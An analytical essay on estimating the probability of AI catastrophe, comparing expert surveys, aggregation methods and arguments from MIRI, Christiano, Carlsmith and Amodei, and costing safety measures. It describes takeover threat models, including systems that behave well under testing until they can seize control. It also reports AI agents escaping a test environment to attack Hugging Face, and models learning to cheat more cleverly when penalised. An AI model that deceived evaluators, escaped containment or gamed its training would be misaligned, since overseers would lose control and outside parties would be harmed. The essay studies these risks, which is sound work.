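A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might ask people to trust it because their earlier forecasts came true. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a forecaster can have a good record and still exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does the same unless it is below 1 percent, in which case G reports 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G under a standard rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability each gave to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, another common rule, F would need about a trillion.

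Those numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, and luck on the ordinary ones hides the small difference on the rare ones. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic rule, and they would disagree on only about 1,000. G would have given each of those events a 1 percent chance, so about ten would happen if G were right, but only about five would. Exaggeration therefore shows up if forecasters answer many questions about unlikely events and someone checks the answers.

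The stronger part of the objection is that forecasting skill may not carry over to unusual questions. A record of calling elections correctly is no reason to believe someone who predicts that aliens will land next year, and a forecaster who was well calibrated on rare floods and coups might still be hopeless on superintelligence. The same doubt applies to AI forecasters. They now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but researchers don't yet know how quickly that skill falls off as the questions become less ordinary.

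### What the surveys asked

Much of the spread in published numbers comes from people answering different questions. In the best-known survey, done in late 2023, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group was asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. That outcome can't be more likely when only one of its possible causes is counted. Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply.

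The largest recent study uses a much looser definition of disaster. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and showed them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Assuming organisations took no new precautions, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, with the highest figure, 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

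"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, so a large enough wave of fraud could meet the definition without killing anyone. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* nevertheless opened with a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions". Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in AI risk tend to give higher probabilities than forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a panel may be unusually worried.

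Their panel also gave probabilities assuming that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, which provides a rare estimate of both baseline and residual risk. The figure for dangerous capabilities fell by about ten points to 12 percent, and the figure for misalignment by eight points to 9 percent. Each expert had to imagine what those efforts would be, so the drop shows how much the panel thinks precautions could achieve, but not which precautions they had in mind.

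The newest figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an AI-related event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert puts it at 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100. Experts and superforecasters nearly agree about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent.

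AI forecasters also estimate the chance of disasters of many sizes for the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that involves Tetlock. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050.

| Who answered, and when | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
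| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | no date | 5% or 10% |
| Risk specialists, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI-related event kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI-related event kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
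| AI forecasters, 2026 | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | under 5% |

The estimates of 21.5 percent and 0.38 percent don't contradict each other, because the first is for a loss of $100 billion in five years and the second is for extinction, a far larger event. But the two groups of 2022 disagreed even about the same event by the same date. Such disagreement also troubles people who are worried about AI. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, whose author gives AI a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, finds all the published aggregates suspect and notes that some differ more than tenfold.

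Some low forecasts may estimate the risk that remains after precautions. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader of Hanania suggested that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or curb the technology. The 2026 survey offers some support for this, since the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

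### The typical risk and the average risk

Even if a government accepts that these numbers are rough and wants to use them anyway, the method of combining them can change the answer tenfold. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist's entry to a 2022 essay contest, starts from a list of six steps that must all happen before out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. It uses estimates of each step's likelihood from 42 people, mostly from online communities that take AI risk seriously. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7 percent, close to the 23.2 percent that people gave when asked for the overall risk directly. The essay combines the answers differently to reach its headline estimate of 1.6 percent, and it argues that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent.

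A simplified example with three steps shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that for each step, half of the experts say 90 percent and half say 10 percent. The average for each step is 50 percent, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5 percent. A modeller can instead pick one expert's answer at random for each step, multiply the three answers, and repeat this many times.

| Answers picked | Chance of picking them | Risk of catastrophe |
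|---|---|---|
| Three high | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two high, one low | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One high, two low | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| Three low | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

In half of the picks, the risk is below 1 percent, because a single low answer makes the product small. The geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root, is 2.7 percent. But the ordinary average is 12.5 percent, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the worst combination. When the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Random picking therefore gives the modeller a lot of information about the typical case but does not reduce the average.

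Someone deciding on a precaution usually needs the average probability. A passenger who must board one of eight aircraft with those risks of crashing, and cannot tell them apart, has a 12.5 percent chance of dying, although half of the aircraft have a risk below 1 percent. Expected loss also depends on the average, because it is proportional to the probability.

The spread matters instead for deciding whether to find out more. If an inspector could identify the worst aircraft, a passenger who avoided it would face a risk of less than 4 percent. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* therefore recommends that funders spend much more on learning whether the world is a high-risk or a low-risk one, for example by studying how hard it is to align AI. The paper also says that its result does not make the danger negligible, since a 1.6 percent chance of dying would make anyone think hard before donating bone marrow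 to a stranger.

The steps may not be independent either. In August 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate strong enough to survive one stage was probably more likely to survive the next, and Trump won the nomination. A world in which AI is hard to align may also be one in which it is hard to contain. If the three answers in the example always went together, half of the cases would have a risk of 72.9 percent and half a risk of 0.1 percent, raising the average to 36.5 percent.

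When the numbers come from different people, a few very high answers can dominate the average. When AI Impacts asked researchers about the next hundred years, the median was 5 percent and the mean 14.4 percent. A decision-maker who thinks the most alarmed respondents are unreliable should give them less weight, but even a small weight can raise the average considerably. Someone who thinks the sceptical group in the 2023 exercise is nine times as likely to be right as the worried group should average their estimates of 0.12 percent and 20 percent to get about 2.1 percent. The geometric mean with the same weights is 0.2 percent, which describes neither group's view and would lead to spending a tenth as much.

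Narayanan and Kapoor see the pull toward higher numbers as a flaw in the forecasts. They point out that the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages people to report the upper part of their range. They say in a footnote that the rule strictly rewards reporting the mean, but that the median may be closer to what people intuitively consider a true belief. For a decision about precautions, the mean is the right number to report.

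### What follows from not knowing

Critics most often reply that ignorance gives no reason to favour a low number. One reader of the 2024 essay asked whether uncertainty doesn't also mean that the estimates could be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why estimates may be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) is a sign of commitment. They mention reasons for underestimates only in a footnote and find them less persuasive. They also state that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about probabilities with no more data behind it than the ones they reject.

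Their defence is that the burden of proof falls on the advocates, who use high estimates to justify limits on people's freedom. This is a serious argument about legitimacy, and people who find 10 percent plausible can accept it. But regulators of chemical plants and reactors put the burden on whoever creates the danger, and they too are protecting people's freedom, in this case the neighbours' freedom from a risk they never agreed to. Better forecasts wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about who should have to prove what.

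Ignorance doesn't justify a high probability either. titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5 percent. That is 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000. People who defend a 5 percent risk from AI only by saying that a lower number would be overconfident are making the same mistake. Whether AI is more like Yellowstone or the election Silver misjudged depends on evidence about AI, such as how systems behave in tests and whether safeguards hold.

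Defenders of forecasting add that the sceptics' words are also forecasts, only vaguer. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" might mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, and nobody can tell later whether they were right. With numerical forecasts, people can also calculate how much an event could change someone's mind. By the rules of probability, if someone gives an event probability q, seeing it happen can multiply their estimate of anything else by at most 1/q. Suppose a worried forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a national power grid, and a sceptic gives it 1 percent. If the attack happens, the worried forecaster's p(doom) can rise by at most a quarter, but the sceptic's can rise a hundredfold.

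Forecasts of unusual events have sometimes been useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent by 11 February 2022, while news outlets were still publishing confident articles that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This was a geopolitical question with a deadline, and geopolitical events are the one kind of unusual event where Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasters have shown skill. The example therefore supports asking forecasters about AI cyberattacks more than it supports asking them for p(doom).

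### A range instead of a number

Some writers prefer not to choose a single probability. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* uses an old distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where there are no past cases to estimate them from. Philosophers who take this view often represent a person's belief as a range, such as 0.1 to 10 percent, and call it an imprecise probability. Under one common rule, an action is clearly right only if it is best for every probability in the range.

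This can be more decisive than it sounds. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of whatever risk of human extinction there is over the next decade, and that all American lives are worth $3,400 trillion, the value used earlier.

| Risk of extinction over the decade | Value of removing a tenth of it |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $340 million |
| 0.01% | $34 billion |
| 0.1% | $340 billion |
| 1% | $3.4 trillion |
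| 10% | $34 trillion |

For someone whose range runs from 0.1 to 10 percent, the measure is worth buying below $340 billion and not worth buying above $34 trillion, but the range doesn't settle the choice between those prices. A measure that costs $10 billion, the most that Shulman and Thornley would spend on AI in their package, is worth its cost if the risk is above about 1 in 34,000. The sceptical group's 0.12 percent by 2100 comes to about 1 in 6,400 per decade if the danger is spread evenly and the catastrophe kills everyone, so the measure would be worth buying even at the sceptics' estimate. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 3,400, and the measure would no longer be worth buying at that estimate. The dispute would then be about how well the measure works, which researchers can study more easily than p(doom).

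Probability ranges can be too wide to settle anything, and the philosopher Adam Elga showed in 2010 that they can also allow foolish choices. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 10 to 80 percent likely to be true. One bet pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. Each bet looks bad at one end of the range, so the rule lets the person refuse both, although together they guarantee a $5 profit. A government could make the same mistake if it judged each safety measure separately and rejected every one as unproven.

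Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt their own version of a robust policy, choosing measures that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Their critics ask why the measures shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. As it stands, the test would rule out most insurance, since a smoke alarm does no good where there is no risk of fire. Better defences against hackers would pass easily, because hospitals and banks need them regardless of what happens with AI. Research on keeping control of systems far more capable than today's might fail the test and still be well worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand.

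### Looking at the pathways

A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal proposes examining the actual routes to disaster step by step, as a more practical alternative to trading estimates of p(doom). Its two writers have spent their careers disputing apocalyptic claims about the environment and say they have no special knowledge of AI. They are sceptical of p(doom) but accept that AI brings real risks. They expect the dangers to resemble old ones more than people admit, with criminals, terrorists and governments using AI to do damage, and they think the remedies are less sweeping than either side supposes.

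The essay's best example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on how AI might cause extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war as a cause because there are too few working warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that AI could secretly make huge quantities of potent greenhouse gases. The essayists wonder why an AI able to take over that much industry couldn't build more warheads. They also object that, under a standard of total extinction, a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions of people counts as a reassuring result.

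Studying pathways to catastrophe shows where a precaution could work, which an overall probability can't do. Harford tells of a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figure could have been exactly right and still useless, because they hadn't considered whether that power would end up in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. A finance minister who knows only that p(doom) is 10 percent similarly can't tell whether to fund screening of synthetic DNA orders, data centre security or alignment research.

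But anyone choosing between pathways still has to judge how probable each one is. The essayists call one well-known scenario, in which an AI destroys the world to make paperclips, "farcical", which amounts to judging it extremely unlikely. They also say there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and that the alarming incidents came from tests designed to push models to their limits. In the main one, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a badly secured test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. The essayists reasonably compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft until something fails. Still, the agents attacked a real company outside the test, and a list of known pathways drawn up that June might well have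 omitted the one they took.

Both sides see value in forecasts of smaller, nearer events. Narayanan and Kapoor favour predicting things that people can later check, such as AI's effects on jobs or military spending, and Harford thinks people might learn something about the larger risks from smaller losses of money or life. In the 2026 survey, for example, the experts and the superforecasters both think that if an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage happens by 2050, it's as likely as not to happen by 2035.

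## The view that catastrophe is likely enough to make the warning too mild

Some researchers think catastrophe is the more likely outcome. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for about two decades. In Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, he says "the most likely outcome" of building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that beats the best human at every mental task, is that everybody on Earth dies. If he is right, a developer who describes catastrophe as possible but unlikely is badly understating the danger.

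Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They don't claim to know how AI will develop, but they consider the outcome an "easy call", according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Similarly, a chess player facing Stockfish, a program no human can beat, can predict that she will lose without knowing which moves it will make.

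The claim that catastrophe is likely depends on how people build AI. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, in November 2026 that superintelligence built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". He added that the typical AI researcher sees about a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all", although the survey question behind that figure also covered permanent disempowerment.

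### How MIRI reaches 90 percent

MIRI's *The Problem* starts by observing that once computers can do a task, they seldom stay at human level for long. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, began with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player within three days. MIRI expects something similar in science and engineering, partly because AI systems will help improve their successors.

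The next step in the argument is that companies try to train AI systems to be persistent, because a system can finish a long project in an unpredictable world only if it keeps finding ways around whatever blocks it. If the system's goal is wrong, this ability becomes dangerous, because a person who wants to switch it off or change its goal is another obstacle. The system doesn't need to hate people for this to happen, just as the chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win.

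MIRI thinks the goal will almost certainly be wrong, because nobody knows how to put a chosen goal into an AI system. A programmer can trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code, but Soares told Mounk that developers grow modern AI through an automatic process that adjusts trillions of numbers until the system behaves well, and that nobody fully understands why the result works. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which helped them do so only until people invented junk food.

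Companies normally test a system, watch it fail and correct it. MIRI argues that this will not work for superintelligence, because a system that can't take over is in a different situation from one that can. MIRI compares testing a system beforehand to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game. A system with the wrong goal would do best to behave well until it had a real opportunity to take over, so the first failure to reveal the problem might be one that people couldn't correct.

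MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity, deliberately or as a side effect, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals. A superintelligence that thought 10,000 times faster than people would do nearly 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively, and they want a worldwide halt.

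The point about testing is the strongest part of this argument, and the problem it describes would be serious even if catastrophe were much less likely. The weakest part is the move from "most possible goals would be disastrous" to "training will produce a disastrous goal". MIRI compares the possible outcomes to lottery tickets, most of which lose, but developers do not draw a goal at random. They can train a system against specific kinds of bad behaviour in thousands of situations, whereas natural selection could not act against a taste for junk food before junk food existed. MIRI replies that a tiger trained not to eat its keeper has not learned to care about the keeper. The same may be true of AI, but the analogy can't show how often it would be, and an estimate of 90 percent requires evidence of that.

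A reviewer for Lawfare called the book's thesis unproven for related reasons. The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If weaker systems fail in visible and limited ways first, people may have time to respond. But MIRI expects many of the most dangerous problems to appear only in systems that are already too capable to correct.

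### Christiano's conditional warning

Paul Christiano reached a similar conditional conclusion from a more optimistic starting point. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, and led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported on 9 September that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Commenters on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) remembered him as the main counterweight to Yudkowsky's pessimism among AI safety researchers.

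In the statement, Christiano writes that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects us to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. He gives two reasons. AI systems may soon automate AI research, and within six months of full automation they could make more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. Developers also train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done.

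His overall estimate of the risk is much lower, at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three. The two claims are compatible because the overall estimate includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence that soon and the chance that people take precautions first. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If loss of control were as likely as not after such a rapid transition, the risk for the year would be about 17 percent. Christiano put it nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, and well above 10 percent if developers go at full speed.

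He gave similar figures in lectures that month, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He said that building AI by the fastest and easiest route would make a takeover "something like a coin flip", but he hopes developers will not take that route and that the real probability is therefore much lower. He agrees with the sceptics that these numbers are not based on a model or a set of past cases. His 50 percent is a baseline risk for reckless development, and his 15 percent is closer to a residual risk.

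### Two ways to build an estimate

To show how they arrived at a probability, people usually break the question into parts. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied them. The right-hand column shows the probabilities a more worried reader might enter.

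| Step | Carlsmith | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI that plans and understands power becomes feasible | 65% | 90% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 95% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 70% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 85% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 70% |
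| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 34% |

The estimates for each step differ by at most 30 percentage points, but the totals differ almost sevenfold. Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable, and he raised his total to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Setting his first two steps to 100 percent and leaving the others unchanged would have given almost exactly 10 percent.

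Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, work from the other direction. They list four ways humanity could survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Disaster happens only if all four routes fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of succeeding when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of disaster is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. It falls to one in 10,000 if each chance is 90 percent, and rises to 66 percent if each is 10 percent. The three philosophers think each route faces serious obstacles. A ban, for example, needs worldwide agreement among competitors who would all gain by breaking it. They conclude that the risk is at least 5 percent.

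Both methods multiply probabilities, and a perfectly consistent person would get the same answer from either. But people tend to doubt whatever story they are asked to believe, and the two methods use opposite stories. The table shows the result for someone who gives the same probability to every item on the list.

| Chance given to each item | Six steps to disaster | Four routes to survival |
|---|---|---|
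| 20% | 0.006% | 41% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 6.25% |
| 80% | 26% | 0.16% |

A reader who finds all such stories far-fetched and gives each item a 20 percent chance would be almost sure of survival using Carlsmith's list, but would put the risk of disaster at 41 percent using the other list.

The estimate also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Cappelen and colleagues derive their four routes from a simpler argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. Someone who gives each premise 50 percent gets 25 percent, four times the 6.25 percent they would get by giving 50 percent to each of the four routes. Critics call this way of getting a low estimate the multiple-stage fallacy. Nate Silver's estimate of Trump's chance of winning the nomination is the standard example.

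Missing a way for disaster to happen would make Carlsmith's total too low, while missing a way to survive would make Cappelen and colleagues' total too high. In his replies to comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced his report, Carlsmith doubted that scenarios outside his six steps made up more than half of the risk. Even if they made up half, the total risk would only be double his estimate.

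A commenter with forecasting experience defended breaking a prediction into steps, because people often overestimate the chance of a dramatic event and working through what it requires corrects them. That is a good reason to use Carlsmith's method for wars. Whether people also overestimate the chance of AI disasters is disputed, so it makes sense to try both methods and examine any large gap between the answers. The two estimates near 5 percent only weakly support each other, because Carlsmith's covers the period up to 2070 and the philosophers' covers a few thousand years.

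### Quoting the lowest number that will do

Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to Carlsmith's 5 percent figure in the comments on the *Draft report*. He thought 95 percent was far too much confidence that no such disaster would occur. He also complained that people who worry about AI habitually publish the lowest probability that still supports their case, so readers never learn what they believe.

His main example was a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked. Karnofsky gave "at least 10%" as the chance of transformative AI within twenty years, or at least 1 percent if he wanted to be very sure, with no upper figure. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe at between 1 and 10 percent, although Bensinger believed most specialists put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent.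 Carlsmith replied that his own evidence about specialists outside MIRI did not fit this, and the researchers who disputed it in the thread agreed to check with a survey.

It is understandable that advocates understate their estimates, because they need only enough probability to pass the cost-benefit test, and a cheap programme can pass it at a risk far below 1 percent. Someone who believes the risk is 30 percent can therefore say "at least 1 percent", win the argument and avoid sounding like a crank. But an official who remembers "1 percent" may later refuse to delay a new system by a year, even if the advocate's real estimate would justify the delay.

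Carlsmith answered that exaggeration is also a danger. He considered it cautious to emphasise the higher estimates when deciding what to prepare for, but tried to lean neither way when stating what he believed. He gave a best guess and a range of 0.1 to 40 percent, which solves most of Bensinger's problem because together they tell readers more than a minimum does.

Each side believes what it says about the risk, but they also disagree about which tone is more persuasive. According to Astral Codex Ten's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, moderates think cautious language keeps governments and universities listening, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully managed messages.

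### Is Amodei's position a false middle?

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, made this complaint about Amodei in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He liked much of Amodei's essay but accused it of "asymmetric bothsidesism". Amodei places himself between people who deny any danger and "doomers", whom he compares to religious believers. Mowshowitz argued that this makes Amodei's position look moderate, although the truth need not lie halfway between the two. He also thought that mild terms such as "autonomy risks", instead of "AI takeover", gave readers an easy way to avoid the point.

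He also objected that the proposed remedies were too small for the danger. Amodei wrote that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable", and that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, contrasted this demand for evidence of danger with Anthropic's 2023 position of assuming that the situation might be very dangerous until there was sufficient evidence that it was not.

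Amodei thinks people who do not build AI every day are much too confident in tidy stories about what training will produce, and that the pessimists treat "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as definitive proof. Their argument assumes that a system pursues a single narrow goal by whatever means work best. But Anthropic's research suggests that models absorb many humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these characters. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model need not work out its methods from the goal alone.

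Yudkowsky responds that the number of goals doesn't matter, because a superintelligence that wants a hundred things has as much use for power as one that wants only paperclips. This answers part of Amodei's objection well. But people also want hundreds of things, and most never try to seize a country because they have scruples about methods. Mowshowitz expects such scruples to fall away as systems become more capable. His prediction is about systems that don't exist yet, so it can't support a probability of 90 percent by itself.

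The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Amodei accepts that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He also says a system might choose to without any general drive for power, for example because it imitates rebellious machines in science fiction or concludes that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. The two sides disagree mainly about how often training will produce a system that tries.

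Evidence on that question has grown since January. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they found an aggressive method that nobody had asked for, as the argument about incentives predicts. Christiano and Wiblin say the attack went much as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take full control. Christiano also reports that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. These findings make the pessimistic argument harder to dismiss as only a story, but they come from systems that people could still stop.

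Amodei is right that the argument is not proof. This is a strong objection to the claim that catastrophe is 90 percent likely, but a much weaker one to a claim of 20 or 30 percent.

### What changes at 50 percent

Suppose the catastrophe in question is human extinction, and compare a risk of 5 percent with a risk of 50 percent.

| | 5% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Americans of removing a tenth of the risk | $17 trillion | $170 trillion |
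| Risk left after precautions that halve it | 2.5% | 25% |
| Share of the risk a year's delay must remove to break even | 15% | 1.5% |
| Extra years of life AI must give each survivor to justify building it | 2 | 40 |

The higher estimate changes little for ordinary safety research. A $3 trillion programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be a bargain whether the risk was 5 percent or 50 percent, so people who hold either estimate can support the same research budget.

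People who put the risk of extinction at 5 percent and people who put it at 50 percent are likely to disagree about delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. At a 5 percent risk, the expected death toll from extinction is 400 million, so the delay has to remove 15 percent of the risk to save as many lives as it loses. At 50 percent, the expected toll is 4 billion, and removing 1.5 percent of the risk is enough. A modest improvement in safety testing might achieve that.

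The last row compares building the technology with never building it. If people have forty years left on average, a 5 percent risk of extinction shortens the average remaining life by two years, which better medicine might well make up for. A 50 percent risk shortens it by twenty years, and because people survive in only half the cases, AI would have to give every survivor forty more years to make up for it. Someone who expects AI to end ageing might still accept that risk. Most people would want a lower one, and even halving it would leave a 25 percent risk, which is higher than the one-in-six risk in Russian roulette.

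A higher probability of catastrophe also weakens the case for racing. If the probability is 5 percent, a careful company can reasonably argue that the world is safer if the company builds powerful AI before a careless rival does. MIRI thinks that any company or country that built superintelligence with present methods would lose control of it, so being first would gain nothing.

MIRI's argument should affect even people who think it is probably wrong. Someone who gives it a one in five chance of being right, and otherwise puts the risk at 3 percent, should put the total at about 20 percent. A year's delay would then be justified, even on the generous assumption about AI's benefits, if it removed about 4 percent of that risk.

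## What different safety measures cost and how much risk they remove

Safety measures range from hiring fifty safety researchers to banning the training of new AI models worldwide. The ban costs so much more that it is justified only if catastrophe is much more likely or the ban reduces that likelihood by much more. Measures between these two include safeguards on models already in use, outside evaluators, delays by single companies and a slower pace for the whole industry. AI companies tried several of these in 2026, so there is now evidence of some of the costs.

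### Research and testing

In September 2026 Anthropic, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposed that the public should be able to see how a lab divides its compute, the chips and computer time used for training and experiments. It also released some figures of its own. Safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers one week at one company, and Anthropic itself decided what to count as safety work.

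Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Gan notes that, according to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If Anthropic spends about three-quarters of its compute budget on research and development, safety work gets roughly $450 million a quarter, or $1.8 billion a year, and other research gets about $7 billion a quarter. Salaries would be extra. The estimate is more likely too high than too low, because some of the compute that doesn't serve customers isn't used for research either.

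That is nearly twice what Shulman and Thornley would have the US government spend on AI safety each year, but less than a hundredth of what Jones's 2025 calculations seemed to justify. Several people have proposed a share instead of a sum. Bengio and colleagues wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, but it dissolved the team in charge within a year.

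Testing and investigation can be cheaper still. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that the compute OpenAI used to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face probably cost $4 million to $15 million. If OpenAI learned from this how to prevent even one worse attack, the money was very well spent.

### Safeguards on models in use

Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run some of its Claude models with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output that would help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei wrote in January that for some models they account for close to 5 percent of the cost of inference, the computing needed to answer users. Anthropic added them because determined users can get past any model's training, and because its tests suggested that models might be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several relevant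 areas.

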